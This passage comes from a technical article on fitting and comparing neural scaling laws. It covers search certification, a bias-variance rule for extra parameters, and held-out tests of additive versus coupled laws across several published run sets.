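3. If a run's observed loss lies outside its interval, every law in the box misses it by at least the distance to the interval. Average the penalties for these unavoidable errors to get a lower bound on the fitting loss in the box.
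4. Discard the box if its bound is higher than the loss of the best law found so far. Otherwise, cut it in half along its widest side and examine both halves.
5. Stop when the best law's fitting loss is within a chosen tolerance of the lowest bound among the remaining boxes.

Suppose the search is checking one-variable laws in a box with E between 1.5 and 1.6 and C between 0.8 and 0.9. For the smallest model, every law in the box predicts a loss between 2.3 and 2.5. If the observed loss is 2.6, these predictions are all at least 4% too low. If the search has already found a law that misses each of ten runs by 0.2%, that law's errors add up to only 2%. With a Huber threshold of 0.001, penalties are nearly proportional to the size of the error. The search can therefore discard the whole box, because every law in it gets a larger penalty from the smallest model alone than the law already found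 gets from all ten runs.

Mlodozeniec and Frei applied the method to four published sets of 81 to 149 runs, including reconstructed Chinchilla and Llama 3 runs. The standard procedure, with 3,125 starting points, returned additive laws whose fitting loss exceeded the minimum by 2% to 180%. These percentages are large partly because the minimum is small. The absolute excess was below 10⁻⁵, equivalent to at most about one percentage point of average prediction error at their threshold of 0.001. But differences between competing laws can be smaller than that. For example, within the fitted range on the full Farseer grid, Videau and colleagues measured average errors of 0.77% for the additive law and 0.41% for the coupled law.

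More starting points usually helped, but on the Llama 3 runs a grid of 32 gave a better fit than the grid of 3,125, because the larger grid did not contain the smaller one's points. Mlodozeniec and Frei also averaged the penalties and kept their software's default tolerances, so some of the excess may come from the same early stopping that affected Hoffmann and colleagues.

### Near-ties

Even a perfect search returns only one law, and others may fit almost as well. For each of the four sets, Mlodozeniec and Frei looked for laws that fitted at least as well as the one the standard procedure returned. They compared these laws' highest and lowest forecasts for models trained on 20 tokens per parameter with 300 times the largest compute in the set. The compute needed to reach a given loss differed between the two forecasts by a factor of 14 to 146, depending on the set.

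This range is partly due to the imperfect search, since fewer laws would have matched a better fit. But the extreme forecasts came from a local search, which may have missed more extreme ones. Certifying the range for a five-parameter law at such a tight tolerance would have taken more compute than was available.

For a three-parameter law, they could certify the range of forecasts from laws that fit almost equally well. They generated ten losses with 2% noise and found two laws whose fitting losses differed by less than 0.12%. At 300 times the largest compute, the two forecasts implied a 75-fold difference in compute. Every law with a fitting loss within 1% of the minimum predicted a loss between about 0.12 and 0.24 at that scale.

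The true loss there, computed from the formula that generated the data, is about 0.045, well outside the certified range. Mlodozeniec and Frei had built that formula by joining two power laws with different exponents, which the fitted formula cannot reproduce. The certificate covers only the search, so it doesn't rule out a wrong formula, but it does make one easier to recognise. The best fit's average error was about 6%, three times the noise level, and with the search ruled out, the most likely cause is the formula.

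### Why a full law cannot narrow the range

Suppose a researcher accepts every version of either law that has a fitting loss below a fixed threshold. Each accepted version of the simplified law is also a version of the full law, with the same fitting loss and forecasts. The full law's accepted versions therefore include all of the simplified law's, and their range of forecasts is at least as wide.

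For example, suppose the true law is L = 1.000 + 2.000/x^0.10, where x is again the compute relative to the smallest run. Suppose also that a law is acceptable if it comes within 0.0025 of every run from x = 1 to x = 100. With the exponent fixed at 0.10, the acceptable forecasts for x = 1,000,000 lie between 1.495 and 1.510. Letting the exponent vary also allows forecasts outside this range, such as 1.45 from a law with an exponent of 0.09.

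A narrow range of forecasts can still miss the true value. With the exponent fixed at 0.09, the laws that still pass the test all give forecasts close to 1.45, and their range excludes the true value of 1.502.

The argument also requires the same threshold for both laws, but Mlodozeniec and Frei judge acceptable fits relative to each law's own minimum. If the full law's minimum is much lower, "within 1% of the minimum" is a stricter standard for it, and its range of acceptable fits can be narrower. This may be why the coupled law gave Ajroldi and colleagues a smaller standard error for β than the additive law did.

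### Changing what the fit minimises

Two fits of the same law can also differ because they minimise different quantities. Videau and colleagues tried a fit that removes the floor E from the search. They took every pair of runs in which the run with the lower loss had at least as many parameters and tokens as the other. They fitted the law to the differences in loss within these pairs, where E cancels, and then chose E to match the typical level of the observed losses. The table gives the average error, in percent, on runs far beyond the full grid.

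| Runs | Additive, usual fit | Additive, pairwise fit | Coupled, usual fit | Coupled, pairwise fit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Farseer | 2.46 | 0.79 | 2.32 | 1.55 |
| SK-Grid | 5.17 | 3.67 | 0.70 | 0.41 |

On Farseer, changing the fit moves the additive law from slightly worse than the coupled law to clearly better, so those seven distant runs are poor evidence for an extra parameter. On SK-Grid, the coupled law is much better with either fit.

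The pairwise fit can also make predictions worse. It raised the additive law's error for longer training on Farseer from 1.98% to 2.61%, and on the L-shaped Farseer grid it more than tripled the coupled law's error far beyond the grid. Videau and colleagues think it helps the additive law partly by giving more weight to runs at the edges of the grid. A comparison of formulas should therefore use the same objective for each, and a ranking that changes with the objective is not very reliable.

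### Errors in the recorded model sizes

Even with a good search and a good formula, wrong inputs can produce a misleading law. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling*, Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025) recalculated the sizes of the 50 models that Hoffmann and colleagues listed, applying a standard size formula to the published architectures. None of the results matched the listed sizes, and the largest discrepancy was 15.2%. A modified size formula reproduced 44 of the listed sizes. But refitting the additive law with the listed sizes and both recalculated sets did not significantly change its parameters, and the best ratio stayed at about 20 tokens per parameter.

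They then distorted the sizes deliberately to see what it would take to change the result.

| Change to the recorded N | Effect on α | Effect on the best tokens-per-parameter ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Multiply every size by a constant | Almost none; A compensates | Shifts, but stays constant as compute grows |
| Add a constant, from −40 to +40 million | Rises from 0.20 to 0.48 | Falls with compute if the constant is negative, rises if positive |
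| Stretch the spread of sizes on a logarithmic scale by a factor s | Divides α by s | Falls with compute if s is above 1, rises if below |
| Add random noise | Much less certain, and somewhat lower | Rises, with much wider intervals |

Schaeffer and colleagues' conclusion that the Chinchilla result is robust holds for errors of the size they found in the published table. A constant added to the parameter counts is more worrying, because including or leaving out embedding parameters has a similar effect. Adding 40 million parameters to the count nearly doubles the apparent exponent for a 42-million-parameter model but changes almost nothing for a 15-billion-parameter one. The loss then no longer follows a power law in the recorded N, so an extra parameter in the scaling law could improve the fit just by absorbing the counting error.

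### Checks before comparing formulas

The first step is to sum the penalties, or to tighten the optimiser's stopping tolerance if the software averages them, which avoids the fault in the original Chinchilla fit. The next step is to add starting points until the lowest fitting loss stops falling and several starts reach it. Keeping the results from earlier starts ensures that the best result cannot get worse. If 1% of random starts lead to the best minimum, 100 starts have a 37% chance of missing it, but 500 have less than a 1% chance.

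A second optimiser is a useful cross-check. Videau and colleagues used 2,000 restarts of L-BFGS for each law and found that CMA-ES, an evolutionary method that needs no gradients, reached equally good fits without careful tuning. Czech, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Problems with Chinchilla Approach 2*, recommend searching only over the exponents α and β. Once these are fixed, the additive law is linear in E, A and B, so least squares can calculate those three directly. This works for squared errors in the loss but not for the usual Huber penalty on errors in the logarithm of the loss, which extrapolates better in Mlodozeniec and Frei's experience.

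The fit of the full law should also use the simplified law's solution as one of its starting points. For the coupled law, this is the fitted additive parameters with k = 1. The search then begins at the additive law's fitting loss, and keeping the best point visited guarantees that the final loss is no higher. For the law with an explicit interaction term, the equivalent start has F = 0. At that point γ and δ don't affect the loss, so several values of each are worth trying.

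Starting from published coefficients should supplement the other starts, because it can lead to a poor local minimum. When Li and colleagues fitted the additive law to the reconstructed Chinchilla runs this way, they got almost the same law back, but the full grid of 4,500 starts found a lower fitting loss. Readers often can't check published papers for this problem, since 23 of the 51 papers in their survey do not describe how the law was fitted.

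When a fitted parameter ends at a limit of the search, the fit needs repeating with a wider limit. In the L-shaped fits to SK-Grid, A ended at its upper limit for both laws, and its standard deviation over five refits was zero to the precision reported. Such apparent precision is a warning sign, as it was with the Chinchilla intervals. The limits were arbitrary, and an A as large as 10⁷ can be reasonable, because with the fitted α of 0.77 it makes the size term about 1.2 for a 1-billion-parameter model. If widening the limit lowers the fitting loss, the earlier comparison was unfair to that law. If the parameter keeps moving while the fitting loss barely changes, the runs determine it only weakly.

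Bootstrap refits, which repeat the whole fit on runs drawn at random with replacement, show how much the estimates depend on the particular runs. They need care when runs are few, because a resample of 12 runs contains only about eight different ones on average, and some resamples contain too few to determine five or six parameters. Another method keeps all 12 (N, D) pairs, adds simulated noise to the fitted law's predictions and refits to those. With either method, each refit needs several starting points and must run until it converges.

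The same refits also show correlations between parameters. In the Chinchilla refit, the trade-off between B and β could account for nearly all the uncertainty in B, so forecasts near the fitted token counts may still be reliable. If a correlation stays close to 1 or −1 after a thorough search, the cause is probably the grid, for example because all the runs lie on one ray, and more starting points will not remove it. The remedy is to add runs that separate the two parameters, or to hold one of them constant and test the simplified law.

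## When an extra parameter improves prediction

Fixing a scaling law parameter at the wrong value biases the predictions, while estimating it from the runs makes them noisier. For a single parameter, we can use a simple rule to find which error is larger.

### The rule for one parameter

Let p be the true value of the extra parameter, p₀ the value at which the simplified law fixes it, and Δ = p − p₀. For the coupled law, the extra parameter is k and p₀ is 1. Assume that the full law is correct, that the measured losses have independent noise with standard deviation σ, and that the law is locally linear, meaning that small changes in its parameters produce proportional changes in each predicted loss. The rule for least-squares fits then follows in five steps.

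1. Raising p by one unit changes the predicted losses of the runs in some pattern. The other parameters can imitate part of that pattern. Let rᵢ be the part they cannot imitate at run i.
2. Only this remainder carries information about p, so the full law's estimate p̂ has a standard error of s = σ/√(Σrᵢ²).
3. At a new point, let g be the change in the prediction when p rises by one unit and the other parameters readjust to fit the runs. The value of g depends on the point and the grid, but not on the noise or on Δ.
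4. The full law's prediction equals the simplified law's prediction plus g(p̂ − p₀).
5. The simplified law's prediction is therefore wrong by −gΔ on average. The full law's prediction is right on average, but the noise in p̂ adds g²s² to its variance. Noise in the other parameters adds the same variance, V, to both.

The expected squared errors are:

Simplified law: V + g²Δ²

Full law: V + g²s²

Because g² multiplies both the squared bias and the added variance, it doesn't affect which total is smaller. Wherever g is not zero, fixing the parameter improves the prediction exactly when |Δ| is less than s.

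The textbook *Linear Model and Extensions* (2024) gives the mean and variance of least-squares estimates when a fit leaves out terms, which is all that step 5 needs. *To Explain or to Predict?* (2011) cites a related inequality by Wu, Harris and McAuley for leaving out q terms. With q = 1 it becomes σ² > Δ²Σrᵢ², the same condition. The inequality is more likely to hold, and the simpler model to predict better, when the data are noisy, the omitted effect is small, the sample is small or narrow in range, or the remaining terms can reproduce most of that effect. A small grid of training runs often has several of these features. A simplified law can therefore predict better than the true law, so a good forecast does not show that the simplified law's fixed value is correct.

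Suppose, for example, that a one-variable law with a known floor is fitted to three models with 100 million, 1 billion and 10 billion parameters, each with 2% noise in its reducible loss. The fit can estimate both A and α, or fix α and estimate only A. If α is estimated, its standard error is 0.0061. The table gives the typical (root-mean-square) prediction error as a percentage of the reducible loss.

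| Model size | α estimated | α fixed 0.004 from its true value | α fixed 0.009 from its true value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| 10 billion | 1.8 | 1.5 | 2.4 |
| 1 trillion | 4.4 | 3.0 | 6.3 |

At 1 billion, the centre of the runs, g is zero and the choice of formula makes no difference. Extrapolating farther from the centre increases the error added by choosing the wrong formula, but doesn't change which formula predicts better.

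### Using the estimated distance

The true distance Δ is unknown, so it has to be estimated by p̂ − p₀. The square of this estimate is Δ² + s² on average, because noise moves p̂ away from p₀ even when the true distance is zero. Subtracting s² corrects for this, and the condition Δ² < s² becomes (p̂ − p₀)² < 2s². The simplified law is therefore preferable when p̂ lies within about 1.4 standard errors of the fixed value p₀.

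*Focused Information Criteria* (2026) derives the same cut-off and notes that, for one extra parameter, it agrees with the Akaike information criterion (AIC), a standard score that penalises a model for each parameter it has. An equivalent rule, which does not need the standard error of p, is to keep the parameter if freeing it lowers the sum of squared residuals by more than 2σ². This requires an estimate of the noise variance σ², for example from repeating runs with different seeds.

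The cut-off can be wrong when the parameter's true value is close to the fixed value. If the noise is normally distributed and the fixed value is exactly right, the cut-off keeps the useless parameter 16% of the time. If the true value is two standard errors from the fixed value, it drops a useful parameter 28% of the time, and at three standard errors it does so 6% of the time.

*Estimation in moderately misspecified models* (2026) asks whether a compromise estimate could do about as well as the better of the two models in each case. Averaging the two laws' predictions is a simple compromise. When the true distance equals one standard error, the average has half the extra squared error of either law. It beats both laws when the distance is between 0.58 and 1.73 standard errors, the range where the data provide the least evidence about which law to choose.

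### Where the rule fails

With several extra parameters, whether the full law predicts better can depend on the prediction point. Suppose that two parameters have independent errors and that each is 0.8 standard errors from its fixed value. If either were the only extra parameter, it would be better to fix it. But at a point where both have equally large effects in the same direction, the biases from fixing them add up to 1.6 units, where one unit is the effect of one standard error in either parameter. The squared bias is then 2.56, while the variances add up to only 2, so the full law is better. At a point where the two effects cancel, the simplified law has no bias and is better. By the inequality of Wu, Harris and McAuley, the simplified law is the better choice in this example, but the inequality concerns the average over the fitted runs, which may lie far from the model that a developer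 wants to predict.

If the errors are independent, the simplified law is still at least as good as the full law everywhere when the squared distances, each measured in standard errors, add up to no more than 1. *Estimation in moderately misspecified models* calls the size of such a safe region the "tolerance radius".

The rule can also fail if the full law is wrong. The full law's prediction then has a bias, m, and the simplified law's bias is m − gΔ, where Δ is now measured from the value that a noise-free fit of the full law would give. These two terms can partly offset each other. With m = 0.02 and gΔ = 0.03, the full law predicts 0.02 too high and the simplified law 0.01 too low, even if the extra parameter is many standard errors from its fixed value. The simplified law can therefore predict better at one distant point by luck and worse at others.

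Strong curvature is a problem because the rule treats the law as linear in its parameters over their plausible range. In the additive fit of Ajroldi and colleagues, β has a standard error of 0.081. If the data term is known at the centre of the grid, then at a hundred times as many tokens, lowering β by one standard error raises the term by 45%, while raising β by the same amount lowers it by 31%. The linear approximation misses this asymmetry. A simulation can replace the approximation by repeatedly generating noisy losses from the fitted full law at the planned (N, D) pairs, refitting both laws each time, and comparing their errors at the target.

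### The rule applied to the OpenEuroLLM runs

Ajroldi and colleagues trained their models for OpenEuroLLM, a European project to develop open language models. They fitted both laws to the smaller models and refitted each law to 1,000 resampled sets of runs to get standard errors.

The coupling exponent k was 0.41 with a standard error of 0.033, so it is about 18 standard errors from 1. The linear approximation is not accurate for a change as large as 0.41 to 1, but 18 standard errors is far enough that k should still stay free for these runs.

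Whether to tie α to β is less clear. The tied law removes one parameter by fixing the difference α − β at zero. The standard error of that difference depends on the correlation between the two estimates. Ajroldi and colleagues do not report the correlation, but the separate standard errors of α and β still limit how large or small the standard error of the difference can be.

| Law | α | β | Difference | Possible standard error of the difference |
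|---|---|---|---|---|
| Additive | 0.281 ± 0.050 | 0.253 ± 0.081 | 0.027 | 0.031 to 0.131 |
| Coupled | 0.491 ± 0.030 | 0.350 ± 0.022 | 0.141 | 0.008 to 0.052 |

In the additive law, the difference is smaller than its standard error for any correlation, so the tie looks harmless. In the coupled law, where k is free, the difference is at least 2.7 times its standard error, so the tie would probably make predictions worse. The coupled law's result deserves more weight, because the rule assumes that the full law is correct and the additive law fits these runs poorly.

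The choice of formula also affects how compute is allocated. Under the tied additive law, the best ratio of tokens to parameters is constant. When compute increases a thousandfold, the ratio rises by a factor of 1.4 under the untied additive law and 3.2 under the coupled law. A researcher who tested the tie only in the additive law would miss most of the increase.

The fitted models came in five sizes and had at most nine token budgets, so there were at most 45 runs. A smaller project with a quarter as many runs, spread over the same range, could expect the standard error of k to roughly double to 0.07. That is still small compared with a distance of 0.59, but not compared with the distance of 0.10 that remains when k is 0.90.

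### The coupled law on held-out runs

Error on held-out points is a more direct measure of prediction than the standard error of a fit. Videau and colleagues fitted both laws to four sets of runs and measured the average error, in percent, on runs inside and outside the fitted range.

| Runs | Fitted k | Law | Inside the range | Larger N | Larger D | Far beyond in both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
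| Farseer | 0.41 | Additive | 0.77 | 1.48 | 1.98 | 2.46 |
| | | Coupled | 0.41 | 0.47 | 0.88 | 2.31 |
| SK-Grid | 0.31 | Additive | 0.81 | 0.83 | 1.44 | 5.17 |
| | | Coupled | 0.33 | 0.39 | 0.58 | 0.70 |
| Farseer, code | 0.77 | Additive | 0.28 | 0.93 | 0.60 | – |
| | | Coupled | 0.24 | 0.67 | 0.26 | – |
| Hoffmann and colleagues | 0.77 | Additive | 0.63 | 1.16 | 0.63 | – |
| | | Coupled | 0.61 | 1.28 | 0.51 | – |

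On the two large grids, where k is well below 1, the coupled law cuts the error by a factor of two to three for larger models and for longer training. Its advantage on SK-Grid grows from about half a percentage point inside the range to 4.5 points far beyond it.

The distant Farseer runs, which include a 25-billion-parameter model about four times the size of the largest in the grid, do not follow this pattern. The coupled and additive laws predict these runs almost equally well. If the coupled law were exactly right, the extra parameter that helps inside the grid should help even more this far outside it. Either the coupled law is not quite right at that scale, or the two laws happen to have biases of similar size on these few runs.

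Coupling helped less where k was 0.77. On Hoffmann and colleagues' runs, it made predictions slightly better for longer training and slightly worse for larger models, with no clear gain overall. Videau and colleagues call the two laws roughly equal on both of these datasets, but the coupled law more than halved the error for longer training on the code runs.

The difference may arise because k is estimated more precisely on the code runs. Over five refits, its standard deviation was 0.03 on those runs and 0.06 on the runs of Hoffmann and colleagues. Refits that share most of their runs understate the uncertainty in k, and if each refit omits a different fifth of the runs, the usual correction roughly doubles these figures. After that correction, k is about four standard errors below 1 on the code runs but only about two below 1 on the Hoffmann runs, so fitting k there instead of fixing it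 at 1 should improve prediction little.

### The test at fixed ratios

Videau and colleagues also tested a more practical forecast on the Farseer runs. Developers often scale up a training recipe at a fixed number of tokens per parameter and predict the largest run from smaller ones. They grouped the runs by this ratio into 14 sets, held out the eight highest-compute runs in each set, and fitted each law once to all the remaining runs pooled together. For comparison, they fitted a separate power law in compute, with a floor, to each set. The table gives the average error in percent.

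| Fit | 1.8–7 tokens per parameter | 10–40 | 56–158 | All sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Additive law | 1.52 | 3.47 | 1.94 | 2.34 |
| Coupled law | 0.45 | 0.88 | 0.42 | 0.60 |
| Separate power laws | 1.32 | 0.77 | 0.86 | 0.99 |

The additive law did worst at 10 to 40 tokens per parameter, the range that includes the usual compute-optimal ratio. The held-out runs at these ratios combine large models with large amounts of data. An additive law fitted to smaller runs misses the extra benefit of increasing both, so its error grows as they increase together. Inside a grid, however, its errors are smallest where model size and data are in balance.

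The separate power laws use three parameters per set, or 42 in all, while the coupled law uses six. The separate laws were slightly better at 10 to 40 tokens per parameter and worse elsewhere. A formula with the right shape can use the runs at every ratio, while each separate law can use only the runs at its own ratio.

### OpenEuroLLM's 1.7-billion-parameter models

The OpenEuroLLM runs provide a test by another team, with different data and a different training schedule. Ajroldi and colleagues searched for a good learning rate and batch size at each (N, D) pair and kept the lowest loss. They then fitted the laws to models with 48 to 983 million parameters and predicted the losses of a 1.7-billion-parameter model at several token budgets.

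The root-mean-square error was 0.0174 for the additive law and 0.0056 for the coupled law, a nearly tenfold difference in squared error, the measure used in the rule. If the seed noise of about 0.0027 also holds at this size, it accounts for about a quarter of the coupled law's squared error but only a small part of the additive law's.

The additive law fitted well at intermediate sizes and budgets but failed at the extremes, which is the pattern a missing interaction produces. However, the test extends only 1.7 times beyond the largest fitted model, and Ajroldi and colleagues caution that the law may not hold at much larger scales.

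### An interaction between model size and replicas

The same question arises for laws with other inputs. *Communication-Efficient Language Model Training Scales Reliably and Robustly* (Charles, Teston et al., 2025) studied DiLoCo, which trains M copies (replicas) of a model in parallel and combines them only occasionally. The paper fitted its laws only to runs with 20 tokens per parameter, so they predict the loss from the parameter count N and from M. It compared four formulas on held-out models with 2.4 billion parameters.

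| Formula | Parameters of the law | Average error at 2.4 billion |
|---|---|---|
| A · N^α · M^β | 3 | 0.44% |
| A · N^α · M^β + C | 4 | 0.35% |
| A · N^(α+βM) + C | 4 | 0.25% |
| A · N^α + B · M^β + C | 5 | 0.43% |

The five-parameter formula predicted only slightly better than the three-parameter one, and worse than both four-parameter formulas. It is additive in N and M, so none of its parameters can describe an interaction between N and M.

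These errors are too low and are not an independent test, because Charles and colleagues started each fit from 256 random points and kept the result that best matched the held-out losses. When they fitted the first formula by ordinary regression, without this selection, its average error was 1.2%. The change in procedure therefore affected the error more than any difference between the formulas in the table.

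The measured losses give better evidence because using them doesn't require fitting a formula. Going from one replica to eight raised the loss by 0.139 for models with 35 million parameters, but by only 0.034 for models with 2.4 billion. An additive formula requires these increases to be equal. They differ by 0.105, far more than typical seed noise, so the additive formula is wrong whatever its coefficients. The first formula fails a similar check because it requires equal percentage increases, and the loss rose by 4.0% for the smaller models and 1.5% for the larger ones.

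The larger models that Charles and colleagues trained also suggest that the first formula needs a floor. With their published coefficients and one replica, it predicts a loss 1.1% too low at 2.4 billion parameters, 1.8% too low at 4 billion and 4.6% too low at 10 billion. A power law without a floor errs in this way when the real losses are levelling off. The two largest models were trained with predicted settings instead of tuned ones, which may have raised their losses somewhat.

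### A missing floor in vision-language models

Nezhurina, Porian and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Robust Comparison of Open Foundation Language-Vision Models and Datasets*, tested a floor directly. They trained two kinds of model: CLIP, which learns to match images with captions, and MaMMUT, which also learns to write captions. Their law predicts the share of images that a model classifies wrongly, using training compute C:

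Error rate = A/(C + B)^α + E

The simplified law sets E to zero, so its predicted error rate eventually falls toward zero. Both laws were fitted to models trained with fewer than 2.5 × 10²⁰ operations, then used to predict the accuracy of three larger models of each kind. The table gives predicted minus measured accuracy, in percentage points.

| Model | Compute (10²⁰ operations) | With floor | Without floor |
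|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 4.1 | −1.4 | +0.8 |
| CLIP | 5.2 | −1.3 | +1.2 |
| CLIP | 11.4 | −1.1 | +2.2 |
| MaMMUT | 2.6 | −0.6 | +0.8 |
| MaMMUT | 6.2 | −1.1 | +1.1 |
| MaMMUT | 14.3 | +0.3 | +3.1 |

The law with a floor had the lower root-mean-square error for both kinds of model, 1.26 against 1.55 points for CLIP and 0.76 against 1.98 for MaMMUT. For CLIP, however, it was less accurate on the two smaller held-out models. The trend counts against the law without a floor, because its predictions become increasingly optimistic as compute grows.

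Nezhurina and colleagues added runs to the fit by raising the compute limit to 5 × 10²⁰ operations. The errors for the two largest CLIP models fell by about half when the formula included the floor, to −0.7 and −0.5 points, but barely changed without it, at +1.1 and +2.1 points. The extra runs reduced noise, but they could not correct the error from fixing the floor at zero.

The confidence intervals show the trade-off between bias and variance. Without the floor, the 95% intervals were about a third to a half as wide as with it, and all six missed the measured accuracy. With the floor, two of the six contained it, and after the extra runs, three of the remaining four did. The intervals reflect uncertainty in the fitted parameters, so they cannot account for bias from a parameter the law leaves out.

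### Signs that a parameter is missing

The residuals of the simplified law are the best evidence of whether a parameter is missing. Apart from noise, the residual at each run is proportional to rᵢ, the part of the missing parameter's effect that the other parameters cannot reproduce, so a missing parameter produces a characteristic pattern in the residuals.

A law that omits the interaction between N and D produces the corner pattern of the four-run test. Its predictions are too high where N and D are both small or both large, and too low where one is small and the other large. Videau and colleagues found that such a law was accurate in the middle but had errors of several percent where model size and data were most out of balance. The coupled law, which includes the interaction, was closer to the measured loss at 76% of the (N, D) pairs and at least four times as accurate at a third of them.

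A researcher with a dozen runs can check for an interaction between N and D by dividing the runs into four groups by whether N and D are small or large. They then average the residuals in each group, add the averages for the groups where N and D are both small or both large, and subtract the other two. With three runs per group and noise of 0.0027, the result has a standard error of about 0.003, so a value above about 0.006 suggests an interaction. The check works best when the groups form a regular grid.

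When a formula leaves out the loss floor, its errors form a curved pattern along a single axis. The first DiLoCo formula predicts a loss that is slightly too low for the smallest models, slightly too high for medium-sized ones and too low again for the largest. The errors for the largest models matter most because they keep growing beyond the fitted range.

A formula can have a high R² and still be systematically wrong, because loss varies so much across a wide grid that even a clear systematic error accounts for little of the total. Inside the Farseer grid, the additive law explained 99.5% of the variation in loss and the coupled law 99.8%. Comparing the size of the residuals with seed noise is more informative because, as *Linear Model and Extensions* shows, leaving out a term raises the expected estimate of the noise variance by an amount that depends on the missing effect.

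Another sign is a fitted parameter that changes with the choice of runs. When a law omits a term, the other parameters partly absorb its effect, and how they do so depends on the grid. On the Farseer runs, the additive law's α was 0.27 on the full grid but 0.39 on the L-shaped grid, while the coupled law's α was 0.32 on both. On SK-Grid, the additive law's floor rose from 1.75 to 2.16, while the coupled law's rose only from 1.14 to 1.18.

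Poorly tuned runs and miscounted model sizes can leave similar patterns. An extra parameter may then improve predictions for held-out runs with the same fault, but not for a large run without it. It is worth retraining one or two of the worst-fitting runs with better settings before adding a parameter to explain them.

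## When extra parameters overfit

An extra parameter can lower a scaling law's error within the range of the fitted runs and still make its forecast for a large run worse. How much worse depends on how many parameters the law already has and, above all, on how far the target run is from the fitted runs.

### Variance and distance from the grid

Suppose that a least-squares fit of a law with p parameters uses n runs, that each measured loss has independent noise with standard deviation σ, and that the law is locally linear. Let J be a matrix with one row per run and one column per parameter. Each entry is the change in that run's predicted loss when the parameter rises by one unit. Let g be the same list of changes for a new point. The noise then gives the prediction at that point a variance of

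σ² · gᵀ(JᵀJ)⁻¹g.

When a law with p parameters is fitted to n runs whose noise has standard deviation σ, the variance of its predictions, averaged over those runs, is σ²p/n for any law. With 45 runs, going from five parameters to nine raises the typical error on the fitted runs from 0.33σ to 0.45σ, which is hardly noticeable. The error has no such limit when the law is used to make predictions outside the grid of fitted runs.

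The table gives the standard error of the predicted loss, in multiples of σ, for polynomials in log N fitted to the losses of nine models. Each model is twice as large as the one before, and all are trained on the same number of tokens.

| Parameters | Middle of the grid | Largest fitted model | 4 times larger | 16 times larger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 (straight line) | 0.33 | 0.61 | 0.84 | 1.1 |
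| 3 | 0.51 | 0.81 | 1.9 | 3.4 |
| 4 | 0.51 | 0.93 | 4.3 | 12 |
| 5 | 0.65 | 0.98 | 10 | 42 |

Seed noise of 0.0027 alone produces an error at the most distant point of about 0.003 for the straight line and 0.11 for the five-parameter curve. You can't see this from the fit, because all four curves have errors below σ throughout the grid. Polynomials are an extreme case, since power laws can bend in fewer ways. But for nested laws, under these assumptions, adding a parameter never lowers the variance of any prediction.

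### Several weak parameters together

By the one-parameter rule, fixing a parameter is better than fitting it when its true value is less than one standard error from the fixed value. Suppose a law has four such parameters, each half a standard error from its fixed value, and their estimates are independent. If a change of one standard error in any of them shifts the target prediction by one unit, fitting all four adds a variance of 4. Fixing them adds a squared bias of 4 if the errors all shift the prediction the same way, 0 if they cancel, and 1 on average if their directions are random. In this example, fitting all four is never better than fixing them and is usually much worse.

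Parameters with similar effects are harder to estimate together. If the effects of two extra parameters on the predicted losses have a correlation of 0.9, adding one parameter multiplies the standard error of the other by 2.3. At 0.99, the factor is 7.1.

Testing several candidate parameters one at a time also raises the chance of keeping a useless one. The usual cut-off of 1.4 standard errors keeps a useless parameter 16% of the time, so with four independent useless candidates, at least one passes about half the time.

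An eight-parameter law that Bryant and Liu designed for repeated data shows the effect of weak parameters. One term shrinks as the total number of training tokens grows, and another shrinks as the number of unique tokens grows. In the reconstructed Chinchilla runs the two counts are equal, so the terms are interchangeable. Their exponents have 95% intervals of 0.11 to 5.1 and 0.08 to 5.1.

The eight-parameter law still forecast well in one test. On the runs with the most compute, which Bryant and Liu kept out of the fit, its root-mean-square error was 0.8%, against 2.3% for the additive law. When they instead held out a random fifth of the runs at a time, it did worse than the additive law, averaging 2.8% against 1.7%, and its error ranged from 0.5% to 9.0% across the five parts. Weak parameters may therefore cause little trouble in most fits and a large error in an occasional one, which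 a single test can easily miss.

### Extra terms that hurt on test runs

*Spend Less, Fit Better* provides a broader test. Li, Li and colleagues fitted each of 65 laws to all the available training runs and calculated R² on separate target runs. Several of the laws are nested, so comparing them shows the effect of adding terms. The table gives the mean and standard deviation of R² over repeated fits.

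| What the laws predict loss from | Simplified law | R² | Full law | R² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sparsity, product form | 4 parameters | 0.52 ± 0.00 | 5 parameters | 0.28 ± 0.00 |
| Sparsity, additive form | 5 | 0.40 ± 0.00 | 6 | 0.27 ± 0.00 |
| Learning rate, batch size, N and D; exponential of a quadratic | 15 | 0.61 ± 0.19 | 20 | −0.88 ± 0.36 |
| Learning rate, batch size, N and D; quadratic | 15 | 0.36 ± 0.09 | 18 | −0.07 ± 0.64 |

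The two pairs of sparsity laws are the clearest cases of a single extra parameter making extrapolation worse. These laws describe networks that use only some of their parameters for each token. Their inputs are the number of active parameters and the ratio of total to active parameters. In each pair, the full law adds one parameter for an interaction between these inputs. The fits used 70 runs and the test used 18. Repeated fits gave the same score, so an unstable search is unlikely to have caused the worse extrapolation.

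The learning-rate laws fail for less obvious reasons. The ten laws have 14 to 31 parameters each, and five have a negative R². But the fits used 2,702 runs, so random noise in the losses should matter little inside the grid. The 20-parameter law adds terms in 1/N, 1/D, 1/b and 1/b², where b is the batch size, plus a multiple of log D − log N. The last term is redundant because the law already contains log D and log N separately.

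The optimiser probably also failed to find the best fit. The 18-parameter law is linear in its parameters, so under squared error it has one best set of predictions for a given set of runs. But its score varied by 0.64 between fits, which suggests that many fits stopped early. One of the added terms is 1/√N, which is about 0.00003 for a billion-parameter model. The term needs a very large coefficient to have a noticeable effect, and an optimiser has difficulty reaching one when the other coefficients are much smaller.

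Parameter count is a poor predictor of which laws fail. The learning-rate law with the most parameters, 31, also had the highest R², 0.75. Among laws that predict loss from the mixture of training text, four of the five with 35 parameters had an R² of 1.00, and the other had −0.81. That task varies the mixture but not the scale of training, so it does not test extrapolation to larger models.

A formula's accuracy also depends on its inputs. Bryant and Liu tested a nine-parameter power law whose slope changes at two points and whose only input is a single number combining model size, data and compute. Its error on the highest-compute Chinchilla runs was 6.7%, almost three times the additive law's. Its error was also high, at 6.4%, on the runs used to fit it, so it was too rigid despite its nine parameters.

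### The record of the Farseer law

Studies disagree more about the nine-parameter Farseer law than about any other. Li, Zheng and colleagues, who proposed it, reported that it reduced extrapolation error by 433% compared with the additive law. An error cannot fall by more than 100%, so they presumably meant that the additive law's error was 433% higher, or about five times as large.

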